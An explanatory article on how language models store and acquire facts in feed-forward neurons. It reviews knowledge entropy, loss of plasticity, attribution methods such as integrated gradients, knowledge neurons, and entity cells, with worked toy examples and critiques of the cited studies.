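Suppose a layer has four neurons, and the first has activations of 2 and −0.8 on a text of two tokens. Its average absolute activation is 1.4. If the other three neurons average 0.2 each, the four neurons' shares of the total are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the layer's entropy is 0.940. A layer with four equal shares of 0.25 would have an entropy of 1.386, the maximum for four neurons. A model made up of these two layers would have a knowledge entropy of 2.326, the sum of the two. The exponential of a layer's entropy is easier to interpret because it is a number of neurons. The uneven layer's is about 2.6, which means it spreads its activation about as widely as that many equally active neurons would.

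Kim and colleagues interpret high knowledge entropy as a sign that the model combines many memories. However, an average over tokens doesn't show how many neurons are active at once. If four neurons are equally active, each on a different one of four tokens, the entropy is at its maximum even though the model uses only one neuron at a time. Like mean activation, knowledge entropy also doesn't account for the length of the value vectors.

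### How much does it fall?

Kim and colleagues measured knowledge entropy on 2,000 documents from the first batch of OLMo's training data, which every checkpoint had already been trained on. Knowledge entropy fell steadily throughout pretraining in both the 1B and 7B models (about one and seven billion parameters). It fell in every layer, and most in the last one. The trend was the same when they measured it on medical abstracts or web pages, and when they counted negative gate outputs as zero. Knowledge entropy also fell in Pythia-1.4B.

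The fall in knowledge entropy is small, though. OLMo 1B has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons, so its maximum knowledge entropy is 16 × log 8,192, or about 144.2. The measured values range from roughly 143.3 to 143.9. At 143.9, activation in an average layer is spread as widely as if 98% of its neurons were equally active and the rest inactive. At 143.3, the figure is 95%. The last layer must have changed more than the average, but even if a single layer accounted for the whole gap between 143.3 and the maximum, it would still use the equivalent of about 40% of its neurons.

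Other measures show much stronger concentration. *Supernodes and Halos* (Cherilyn and Safaai, 2026) estimates how much removing a neuron would raise a model's prediction error. The estimate is the squared product of the neuron's activation and the gradient along its value vector (how fast the error changes as the layer's output moves in that direction), averaged over tokens. In OLMo-2-7B, the top 1% of neurons in a layer accounted for 18.6% of the layer's total early in pretraining and 71.7% at the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top neurons by this measure overlapped only weakly with the most active ones. They also varied with the type of text. The top 1% for encyclopedia articles, web pages, code and scientific papers had an average Jaccard similarity of only 6%.

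*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar trend for a grammatical task in a Pythia model with about one billion parameters. The core set of neurons behind the effect shrank from 555 at an early checkpoint to 31 at the last one, and successive sets mostly kept the same members. Influence therefore seems to concentrate in fewer neurons during pretraining, but average activation captures little of this change.

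Some statistics stop changing sooner. In the models that Cetin and colleagues trained to be sparse, the number of active neurons per token settled after about 1,000 steps, or a billion tokens.

### Do later checkpoints learn less?

To test whether the decline affects learning, Kim and colleagues took OLMo checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and trained each further on about 210 million tokens of abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. They mixed in 130 paragraphs about invented people and things. The models saw 70 of these paragraphs in ten different wordings, spread over the training run, and the other 60 only once. Afterwards, they tested the models on 1,950 sentences that each end with one of the invented facts.

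Acquisition is the relative improvement in the log probability that the model gives to the correct endings. Forgetting is the relative drop in average performance on six general tests of science and common sense. Kim and colleagues mainly used a learning rate of 0.0004, which sets the size of each update to the weights, but they also tried a higher and a lower one. These are the results for OLMo 1B:

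| Measure | Learning rate | Step 118,000 | Step 369,000 | Step 554,000 | Step 738,000 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | 0.0001 | 21.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 22.6% |
| Acquisition | 0.0004 | 25.2% | 24.8% | 21.4% | 18.8% |
| Acquisition | 0.001 | 17.3% | 15.7% | 10.7% | 5.0% |
| Forgetting | 0.0001 | 2.4% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Forgetting | 0.0004 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.0% | 19.5% |
| Forgetting | 0.001 | 16.7% | 20.3% | 23.0% | 23.5% |

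At the main learning rate, later checkpoints learned less and forgot more. The final checkpoint even became worse at predicting facts it had seen only once. Kim and colleagues report that knowledge entropy has a correlation of 0.94 with acquisition and −0.96 with forgetting. They recommend starting further training from a checkpoint around the middle of pretraining, which gave the best results overall.

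These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The reported p-values imply that each rests on about ten data points. Knowledge entropy falls steadily over pretraining, so it would correlate with measures of learning if later checkpoints learned less for any reason. The entropy of attention and of the model's predictions also fell over the same period, and the number of training steps rose.

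The learning rate matters too. At 0.0001, the final checkpoint learned slightly more than the earliest one, although each checkpoint's knowledge entropy was the same as before. Forgetting still tripled, so late checkpoints are more fragile in some way, but they are not inherently unable to learn. OLMo's developers lowered the learning rate during pretraining, so the final checkpoint had reached its state through small updates, and 0.0004 may have been too high for it.

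### Why might concentrated activation hinder learning?

Kim and colleagues suggest that the most active neurons absorb most of the updates. An FFN's output is the sum of mᵢvᵢ over its neurons, so the gradient for a value vector is

gradient for vᵢ = mᵢ × gradient for the FFN's output

The second factor is the same for every neuron in the layer, so in the uneven layer above, the first neuron's value vector would get a gradient seven times as large as each other neuron's. New facts would then repeatedly overwrite that vector, which would explain both poor learning and forgetting.

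That is how plain gradient descent works, but Kim and colleagues trained their models with AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If one neuron's gradients are always a seventh as large as another's, this division largely cancels the difference, and both value vectors move by similar amounts. Active neurons still matter more, since a change in vᵢ affects the output in proportion to mᵢ. With plain gradient descent, the first neuron would account for about 94% of the change in the layer's output, because its activation scales both the update and the update's effect on the output. With equal-sized updates, it would account for 70%. The mechanism may therefore be real, but it should be weaker than the formula suggests.

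### Raising the least active neurons

Kim and colleagues then tried to raise the activations directly. In each layer of the final OLMo 1B checkpoint, they selected the half of the neurons with the lowest average activation and multiplied each one's key by

q × (layer's average activation) / (neuron's average activation)

With q = 1, this raises each selected neuron to the layer's average. In the four-neuron layer, the average is 0.5, so the three weak neurons would go from 0.2 to 0.5 and the entropy would rise from 0.940 to 1.261. The researchers then trained the modified model on PubMed and the invented facts as before.

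The modified model generally learned more and forgot less than the original when q was 1 or above, but did worse on both when q was 0.5. Raising the activations of more neurons helped further, up to a point, but selecting 90% of them did harm, probably because it also lowered some that were already very active. Spreading out the model's attention by dividing the attention scores by a constant before the softmax worked less well than raising the FFN activations.

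The experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because the modified and unmodified models come from the same checkpoint and differ only in their FFN keys. Training time and the pretraining learning rate therefore can't explain why one learned better, so the difference must come from the change to the keys.

It is less clear that evenness was the reason. Multiplying the keys also makes half of the layer's activations larger, which increases the effect of any update to their value vectors. A control that raised a random half of the neurons by the same factors would show whether it matters that the neurons were quiet. The modified model also still did worse than mid-training checkpoints with similar knowledge entropy, so two models can have similar entropy and learn differently. The same treatment made the end results worse when Kim and colleagues applied it to the checkpoints at 118,000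 and 369,000 steps. They conclude that restoring a model's ability to learn would take more fundamental changes. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0001 cut the final checkpoint's forgetting from 19.5% to 7.3% and raised acquisition by almost four points, without any change to its neurons.

### Do other models show the same pattern?

Kim and colleagues found the opposite relationship in the one other model family they tested. Pythia-1.4B's knowledge entropy fell during pretraining while its ability to acquire new facts improved. They point out that Pythia was trained on only about a tenth as many tokens as OLMo, and suggest that its training ended before the stage at which learning starts to decline. This explanation is plausible, but it still means that falling entropy doesn't always go with worse learning.

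Later studies support the broader claim that long pretraining can make models harder to change. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that extra pretraining can worsen results after fine-tuning. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) studied plasticity, a model's ability to keep learning from new data. They trained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters, on eight languages in turn and repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and recorded how fast the copy's error fell.

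All eight models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, though larger ones did so later. The smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and one with 83 million parameters after the seventh. Three small models also declined when the languages were mixed, so abrupt changes of language are not the only cause. The researchers extrapolate from the trend with size that a model with a billion parameters would start to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens.

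Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also tested a statistic very close to knowledge entropy. They divided each neuron's average absolute activation by the layer's average, which equals its share pᵢ times the number of neurons, and called the neuron dormant if the result was at most 0.01. Dormant neurons became more common in the models with 53 million and 106 million parameters, and more than 95% of the neurons in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model were dormant. But in a model with 12 million parameters, which had the most severe loss of plasticity, the proportion of dormant neurons stopped rising after the fifth cycle while the loss of plasticity kept getting worse. They found no single measure that tracked loss of plasticity in all models.

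*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that two models with similar pretraining error can differ in how well they adapt to new tasks, depending on how strongly weight decay pushed their weights towards zero during pretraining.

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic updates by training six open models from three families on educational web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff. They then tested the models on questions about the news. Models with more pretraining tokens per parameter generally gained less on recent events (a rank correlation of −0.63), though Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. Öncel and colleagues warn that the families also differ in data and architecture.

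Their results on forgetting differ from those of Kim and colleagues. Five of the six models improved on questions about events before their cutoff, and average scores on thirteen general tests hardly changed. One reason is that 60–70% of the web addresses in the new data had appeared in earlier crawls, so some of the training repeated old material. Another is that the researchers tried several learning rates for most models and reported the best result, while a single rate would have favoured some models. Averages can also hide losses. On true-or-false questions about older events, OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 26.0% of the questions and from right to wrong on 9.3%.

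The most direct challenge to the idea that updates should reach many neurons comes from Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B on texts about ten well-known subjects while changing only the FFN value vectors. Their comparison covered training all of them, only the most active, all except the most active, and a random selection of the same size. This is the resulting accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the subjects:

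| Value vectors trained | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| All | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Most active | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| All except the most active | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Random selection | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Concentrating the updates on active neurons worked best in both models, which is the opposite of what the overwriting explanation predicts. The test is small, and the scores vary a lot, by 0.1 to 0.3. The models also knew something about the subjects beforehand, whereas Kim and colleagues taught theirs invented facts. Updating active neurons may work well for improving existing knowledge but badly for adding unrelated knowledge.

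### How does the ability to recall facts develop?

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers on artificial biographies that gave each person six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the models on each person's attributes using wordings the models hadn't seen for that person, so the models couldn't succeed by memorising sentences. The models first learned which answers are common in general. They then stopped improving for a while, longer when the data included more people, before learning facts about individuals.

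During the plateau, attention was learning to find the person's name. To show this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model from scratch but made it use the attention patterns of an older one. When those patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. They conclude that the attention needed for recall forms before the FFN memories, because without it the error signal doesn't reach the tokens where the FFN should store the fact.

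When they then trained the models on new people, accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a single FFN without attention showed the same collapse, so the damage probably occurs in the FFN memories. This fits the overwriting part of Kim and colleagues' explanation. But in further experiments where the set of people changed regularly, the models learned new people more easily as training went on.

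Real models are harder to follow, partly because they learn different facts at very different times. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that OLMo learns many facts early and that a fact's frequency in the training data strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. In *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues tested 160 well-known facts on 40 early checkpoints of OLMo-7B and on the final model. Of the 2.7 trillion tokens in pretraining, the model needed about 104 billion to reach 80% accuracy on places, such as capitals, and about 293 billion to reach it on people, such as film directors.

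Hakimi and colleagues also traced which attention heads and FFNs contributed to each answer. The number of contributing heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024, and heads that served only one fact changed often. The 32 FFNs were more stable and mostly contributed to all kinds of tokens, though many came to specialise in answers around the time accuracy passed 80%. The FFNs' contents may still have changed, since the analysis treated each FFN as one unit. Hakimi and colleagues also used a stricter threshold for FFNs than for heads, and they note that a unit of thousands of neurons will tend to look general.

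Hong and colleagues examined neurons in ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. For each of 525 subjects from Wikipedia, they found the neurons whose activations differed most between questions about that subject and questions about other subjects. They set these neurons to zero and measured how much more this hurt the model's performance on the subject than on unrelated questions. The difference was close to zero until step 210,000 and still small at step 510,000. It became substantial only between steps 610,000 and 910,000, when accuracy also improved most.

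This seems much later than in Hakimi and colleagues' study, but the questions were harder because they asked about details of randomly chosen articles. Early accuracy was also close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the early checkpoints may not have been able to handle the question format.

*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) also finds that processing becomes more concentrated as models learn. It measures an entropy over the connections between a model's components that matter for recalling a fact. As models learned new facts in further training, this entropy fell, quickly at first and then more slowly. A model that concentrates its processing on fewer parts may therefore have learned to retrieve facts efficiently, even if the same concentration later makes some kinds of learning harder.

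## Can activations identify the neurons behind a particular fact?

To find the neurons a model uses when it completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin", a researcher has to run the model on that prompt, because averages over thousands of documents don't show which neurons it uses for a particular fact. The researcher then picks a few neurons out of tens or hundreds of thousands, either by taking those with the highest activations or by estimating how much each neuron raises the probability of "Dublin" and taking those with the highest estimates.

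The two methods can give opposite answers even in the toy network from the first section. Suppose its FFN is in the last layer and the right answer is "Warsaw". Neuron 1 has an activation of 1 and neuron 2 has an activation of 2:

| Change | Final vector | Probability of "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3) | 11.9% |
| Neuron 1 set to zero | (1, 3) | 1.8% |
| Neuron 2 set to zero | (2, 2) | 50.0% |

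Neuron 2 is twice as active, but its value vector points towards "London", so choosing neurons by activation picks the one that does most to prevent the right answer.

Setting neurons to zero one at a time, as in the table, measures each one's effect directly. But even BERT-base, a small model, has 36,864 neurons, so this would take that many runs for every prompt. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effects from gradients.

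### Attribution by integrated gradients

A neuron's gradient is the rate at which the answer's probability changes with the neuron's activation. One backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons. Multiplying a neuron's gradient by its activation gives a rough estimate of its contribution, but the estimate fails wherever the probability has levelled off.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to illustrate the problem. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the estimate gives x no credit, although f would be 0 if x were 0. The gradient is similarly close to zero when a language model is already almost certain of its answer.

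Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the path from a baseline to the actual value. With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in x, which is 2, gives the correct contribution of 1.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied this method to FFN neurons, with an activation of zero as the baseline. If m is a neuron's activation, P is the probability of the correct answer and P′ is its gradient, the neuron's attribution score is

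Attr = m × ∫₀¹ P′(αm) dα

Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with gradients at 20 evenly spaced points:

Attr ≈ (m / 20) × [P′(m/20) + P′(2m/20) + … + P′(m)]

For neuron 1 of the toy network, the exact integral is 10.1 percentage points, the difference between 11.9% and 1.8%. The 20-step approximation gives 10.6 percentage points.

For a single neuron, attribution is a roundabout way of calculating the effect of setting that neuron to zero. Attribution saves time only if it scales many neurons at once. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds per fact with nine prompts. Scaling one neuron at a time would have taken about 6.6 million gradient calculations per fact, so they presumably scaled whole layers.

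Growing all the activations in the toy network from zero together changes the scores to about +21 points for neuron 1 and −21 for neuron 2. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the scores always add up to the total change from the baseline. The two scores cancel here because the layer as a whole leaves the probability of "Warsaw" unchanged at 11.9%. Their signs match the effects of removing each neuron alone, but their sizes don't.

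### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai and colleagues used BERT-base, a model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. It has 12 layers, each with 3,072 neurons without gates. They scored the neurons at the position of the blank, where the model predicts the answer.

A neuron can score highly because it helps with grammar or responds to the wording of the prompt. To filter out such neurons, the researchers tested each fact with several prompts from ParaRel, an expert-written collection with about nine wordings for each type of fact. They kept a neuron only if it scored at least a fifth as high as that prompt's top neuron on a minimum share of the prompts, initially 70%.

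The experiment covered 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts and identified an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. That average is weak evidence of how many neurons a fact needs, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the minimum share for each type of fact until the average was between two and five. For the capital of Ireland, they found two neurons, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10. Most of the neurons they found were in the top layers.

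For comparison, they ran the same procedure with the raw activation in place of the attribution score:

| | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts of the same type | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts of different types | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Answer's probability when neurons are set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Answer's probability when activations are doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

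The changes in probability are relative, so a 29% cut takes an answer from 50% to about 35%. The neurons chosen by activation had little effect on the probability. About half of them were the same even for two unrelated facts, so those shared neurons can't be specific to either fact.

The interventions are not a fully independent test of the attribution score, because the score already estimates how much the answer's probability would fall if a neuron were set to zero. Setting high-scoring neurons to zero should therefore lower that probability. The results still show that the estimates are roughly right and that the effect persists when the prompt is reworded.

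The researchers' second test used text that had played no part in choosing the neurons. They collected web texts that mention both the subject and the answer of a fact, and hid the answer. They compared these with texts that mention only the subject, and with random prompts. These are the average activations:

| Text | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
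| Subject only | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Random | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The most active neurons are only about 10% more active on texts about the fact than on random text. They resemble neuron B in the earlier example, which adds the same vector at every token. The neurons chosen by attribution barely activate on random text. On texts about the fact, their activations are a fifth as large as those of the most active neurons, so ranking neurons by activation size would miss them.

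The control texts aren't a perfect comparison, because the hidden word in the first group is always the answer, often a name, while in the second it is a random word from the text. So some of the difference between 0.485 and 0.019 may come from neurons that respond whenever the next word should be a name.

### Value neurons and query neurons

BERT is a small model from 2018 that doesn't generate text in the usual way, so these results needed checking in models that do. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, compared methods that need no gradients, on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. Each method chose ten FFN neurons per question, and the researchers set those neurons to zero. A good method should lower the probability of the right answer:

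| Neurons ranked by | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Size of activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Activation × length of value vector | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Answer's rank in the value's vocabulary projection | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| That rank combined with activation | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |

Removing the ten most active neurons made the right answer slightly more likely. Including the length of the value vector in the ranking hardly helped. A neuron with a long value vector and a high activation strongly affects the output, but the effect may favour a different word. Activation adds useful information once the ranking accounts for which words the value vector promotes (fifth row).

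The best method adds one neuron's contribution to the residual stream as it was before the FFN and measures the change in the answer's log probability. In the toy network, adding neuron 1's contribution raises the probability of "Warsaw" from 11.9% to 50%, a score of 1.43, while adding neuron 2's lowers it to 1.8%, a score of −1.89. Yu and Ananiadou call the high-scoring neurons value neurons because they write the answer into the stream directly. In Llama-7B they are in layers 17 to 31, in the deeper half of the model.

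A value neuron is active because something earlier in the network added a vector that matches its key. To find the cause, Yu and Ananiadou calculate the dot product of that key with each earlier neuron's contribution to the stream. They call the earlier neurons that activate the value neuron "query neurons." In the toy FFN, for example, an earlier neuron that added (0, 2) to the input would raise neuron 2's activation by 2. This calculation is only approximate for Llama, whose neurons also have a gate that earlier neurons could influence.

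Query neurons can matter as much as value neurons, although they may not contain anything about the answer. Zeroing the top 1,000 query neurons in shallow layers cut the answer's probability by about 95% in both models, while zeroing 1,000 random neurons cut it by about 1%. A search limited to neurons that promote "Dublin" would miss query neurons. They are also hard to interpret, since few have value vectors related to the answer.

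The value neurons are easier to interpret, but they are not specific to one fact. For example, one value neuron in GPT2-large has top tokens that include "Chile", "Nicaragua", "Finland" and "Ireland", so it could help with any question about a country. *ACE* (2025) applies the distinction between query and value neurons to Qwen3-8B on questions that require several facts, and finds that producing the final answer depends on a small set of interpretable neurons.

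### How reliable is attribution?

Attribution can also choose neurons that have little to do with a particular fact. Chen, Dejl and Toni converted questions to multiple choice and tested how selectively the chosen neurons affect Llama-2-7B's answers. They divided the change in the right answer's probability on related questions by the change on unrelated ones, so a ratio of 1 means no selectivity. On questions about school subjects, neurons chosen by activation and neurons chosen by a version of Dai's attribution method both scored 1.0, whether the researchers boosted or suppressed them.

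The explanation seems to be that some neurons contribute to almost every answer. Chen, Dejl and Toni found neurons that promote option letters such as "A" and "B", or words like "the". They therefore multiplied each neuron's attribution score by

log(number of questions / (1 + number of questions whose list includes the neuron))

With 552 questions, a neuron on the lists for 5 of them gets a factor of 4.5, and one on the lists for 275 gets 0.7. Also removing the most common neurons altogether raised the ratio for school subjects to 4.4 for boosting and 5.6 for suppressing. On questions about facts in six languages, the ratio reached 41.2 for boosting and 36.0 for suppressing.

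The rewording filter can't remove neurons that contribute to every prediction, because they also contribute to every wording of one fact. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, applied integrated gradients to the last layer of GPT-2 small and took the top 20 neurons for each of 20 prompts. Eight neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the facts were unrelated. Setting each prompt's 20 neurons to zero raised the answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average. Removing neurons with high positive scores should lower it, so perhaps the ranking ignored the sign of the scores, or the neurons interact so strongly that their separate scores don't predict the effect of removing them together.

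The filter also assumes that different wordings of a fact use the same neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this by finding the neurons for each wording separately and calculating the share that appeared for more than one wording. It classified a fact as inconsistent if this share was below a threshold. It used three attribution methods, and the facts that were inconsistent under all three made up 42% of the total in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B. In LLaMA3-8B, the average share of neurons that Dai's method found for more than one wording was only 3% for the inconsistent facts and 16% for the others.

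The percentages depend on the threshold, but an intervention supports the distinction. Chen, Cao and colleagues found that erasing the weights of the neurons identified for one wording hardly affected the model's answers to other wordings of inconsistent facts. Erasing the neurons for all wordings worked better but doubled LLaMA3-8B's perplexity on ordinary text. So for many facts in larger models, attribution finds neurons for a particular wording of the question, and the filter would discard most of them.

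Researchers separately dispute whether any of these neurons store the fact, partly because *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that the same method finds similar neurons for grammar.

### Neuron activity while a model reasons

If researchers have identified the neurons behind a fact, they can check whether those neurons are active when a model needs the fact for a longer task. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) does this with questions such as who chairs the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice car. The model has to recall that General Motors makes the car, and then who chairs General Motors. The study includes a question only if the model can state both facts separately. It finds each fact's neurons by integrated gradients and averages their activations.

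In Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, the average was 8–13% lower on the combined questions than on separate questions about each fact. When the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, the average was 1–17% higher. The study concludes that models often fail to recall facts they know, and that reasoning in steps helps them recall those facts.

But the neurons were chosen using those same separate questions. Neurons that stand out on one set of prompts will tend to be less active on any other set, even if the model recalls the fact just as well. Measuring the neurons of unrelated facts on the combined questions would have shown how much of the drop came from this selection effect.

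The interventions are more convincing because they include random neurons as a control:

| | Mistral-7B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected by amplifying both facts' neurons | 31% | 35% | 38% |
| Wrong answers corrected by amplifying random neurons | 3% | 18% | 1% |
| Right answers lost by setting both facts' neurons to zero | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Right answers lost by setting random neurons to zero | 9% | 26% | 4% |

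The study infers that failed recall causes more than a third of the reasoning errors. However, the answer to the second fact is also the final answer, so amplifying its neurons pushes the model towards the right answer whatever caused the error. The neurons for the first fact are a better test, because its answer, General Motors, is only an intermediate step. Amplifying them alone corrected 18–21% of wrong answers. Amplifying random neurons corrected far fewer in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, but about as many in LLaMA2-7B.

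The study also uses activation to detect shortcuts, which are correct answers that the model reaches without recalling both facts. It counts a fact as recalled if the fact's neurons are active enough compared with their activation on the separate question. By this standard, 44% of Mistral-7B's correct answers were shortcuts, falling to 9% when the prompt included worked examples. These figures depend on the threshold and on the assumption that a fact uses the same neurons in every context. The results of Chen, Cao and colleagues call that assumption into question.

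### Entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to a particular entity, such as a person or place, across different prompts about it. For each of 200 popular entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every FFN neuron's activation at the last token of the entity's name.

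To compare the neurons, they first standardised each activation, using the neuron's mean and standard deviation on 399 generic prompts, which gives a number z. A neuron's stability score for an entity is then

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

Suppose a neuron has z values of 8, 9 and 10 on three prompts about Dublin. Its score is the squared mean divided by the standard deviation, 81 / 0.82, or about 99. Another neuron with values of 1, 9 and 17 has the same mean but a score of only 12. A neuron that activates at about 5 on all text has z values close to zero, so it scores almost nothing, though it might rank first by raw activation.

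The highest-scoring neuron for each entity is its candidate "entity cell". In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers. The candidate for Dublin is neuron 3121 in layer 4. The BERT neurons for the capital of Ireland were near the end of the network, but Dai and colleagues recorded activations where the model produces the answer, while Yona and colleagues recorded them where it processes a name.

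Misspellings, acronyms and names in other scripts mostly led to the same neuron, and Yona and colleagues conclude that these neurons represent an entity's identity, not a particular string of tokens. But their list of neurons suggests that the string still matters. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. In both pairs, the names end in the same word, which is where the researchers measured.

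In the first of two tests, Yona and colleagues multiplied a cell's activation by a negative number. Multiplying the Obama cell's activation by −3 cut a measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 had a similarly selective effect. This intervention is harsher than setting the activation to zero because it pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. It shows that the cell can disrupt recall, but the model might still recall the facts if the activation were set to zero.

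Second, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average internal vector of an entity, and switched on one cell. They used 109 questions for which the model ranked the right answer in its top five when given the real name. It did so for 63.3% of the questions with the right cell switched on, compared with 1.8% with another entity's cell or no cell. The researchers tried multipliers of up to 200 for each entity and reported the best one, which inflates the result, but the gap is too large for this to explain all of it.

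The results were weaker in other models. The first column of numbers shows how many of the 200 cells selectively disrupted recall, and the second shows how many of those also passed the injection test:

| Model | Disrupted recall | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top cell as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, so the cells survive fine-tuning. Results were less clear for Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family. In most models, a single cell that gives access to what the model knows about an entity seems rare. The method looks for individual neurons, so it could miss entities that a group of neurons represents together.

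### Which comparisons carry information?

The stability score uses only activations, like the ranking that failed in BERT, but it compares each neuron with itself on other text. The BERT ranking compared different neurons on the same prompt. Their activations aren't directly comparable, because a large activation may scale a short value vector and because some neurons are usually more active than others. Comparing one neuron across prompts avoids both problems, since its weights and usual activation level stay the same.

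Such a comparison finds different neurons depending on what the prompts have in common. Dai and colleagues kept the fact and varied the wording, while Yona and colleagues kept the entity and varied the question. Prompts can also share a relation, such as "capital of". *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) finds neurons in Llama-2 whose activations distinguish prompts about one relation from other prompts. Disabling more of these neurons impaired recall of more facts of that type, but some facts were much more sensitive than others. A neuron that is active on "The capital of Ireland is" and inactive on random text could therefore respond to Ireland, to capitals or to the fact itself. Comparing the prompt with "The capital of France is" would rule out a neuron that responds equally to all capitals, and comparing it with "The currency of Ireland is" would rule out one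 that responds equally to anything about Ireland.

Even a well-chosen contrast doesn't show which answer a neuron promotes, since that depends on its value vector and on later layers. In the experiment by Yona and colleagues, 69 of the 200 most stable neurons in Qwen2.5-7B failed the first causal test. Combining the contrast with a gradient supplies the missing information. Arora and colleagues do this by using a second prompt in place of the zero baseline. To find neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B write "are" after "The parents", they calculate

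score = (activation on "The parents" − activation on "The parent") × gradient

where the gradient measures how the neuron affects the model's preference for "are" over "is". A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however active it is.

Arora and colleagues also replaced integrated gradients with a faster method called RelP. It treats the model as linear around the given prompt by holding the attention weights and the curved part of each activation function fixed, so it needs only one backward pass. In their tests, integrated gradients took ten passes and usually found less compact sets of neurons. However, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reports that the two methods share 44 of their top 50 neurons in a Pythia model with about one billion parameters.

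Arora and colleagues applied neuron attribution to questions that ask for the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons for separate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations.

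## Does a neuron that affects a fact also store it?

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a neuron is active when the model states a fact, that changing the neuron changes the answer, and that the neuron stores the fact. Interventions like those of Arora and colleagues show the second for certain neurons, but not the third. A neuron stores a fact only if its own weights supply the connection, such as the one between Poland and Warsaw. If another part of the network has already supplied that connection, the neuron may only strengthen or weaken it.

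Suppose the toy network has another neuron, whose value vector, (1, 1), raises the scores of "Warsaw" and "London" equally and lowers that of "and". If the stream at the last layer is (0, −1), "and" is the most likely next token and "Warsaw" has a probability of 26%. An activation of 1 moves the stream to (1, 0) and raises "Warsaw" to 84%, so setting the neuron to zero would lower the probability of the right answer by 58 percentage points. But if the stream had been (−1, 0), the same activation would have raised "London" from 26% to 84%. The neuron makes the model name a city, but which city depends on the rest of the network.

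Entity cells may work in a related way. Switching on the Obama cell can help the model output the name of X's spouse, but the cell adds the same vector whatever the question, so other parts of the network must turn that vector into the name. Yona and colleagues call the cells access points. One cell was enough for 41 of the 79 entities in their injection test, and switching on several cells at once added only one more entity.

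### Causal tracing

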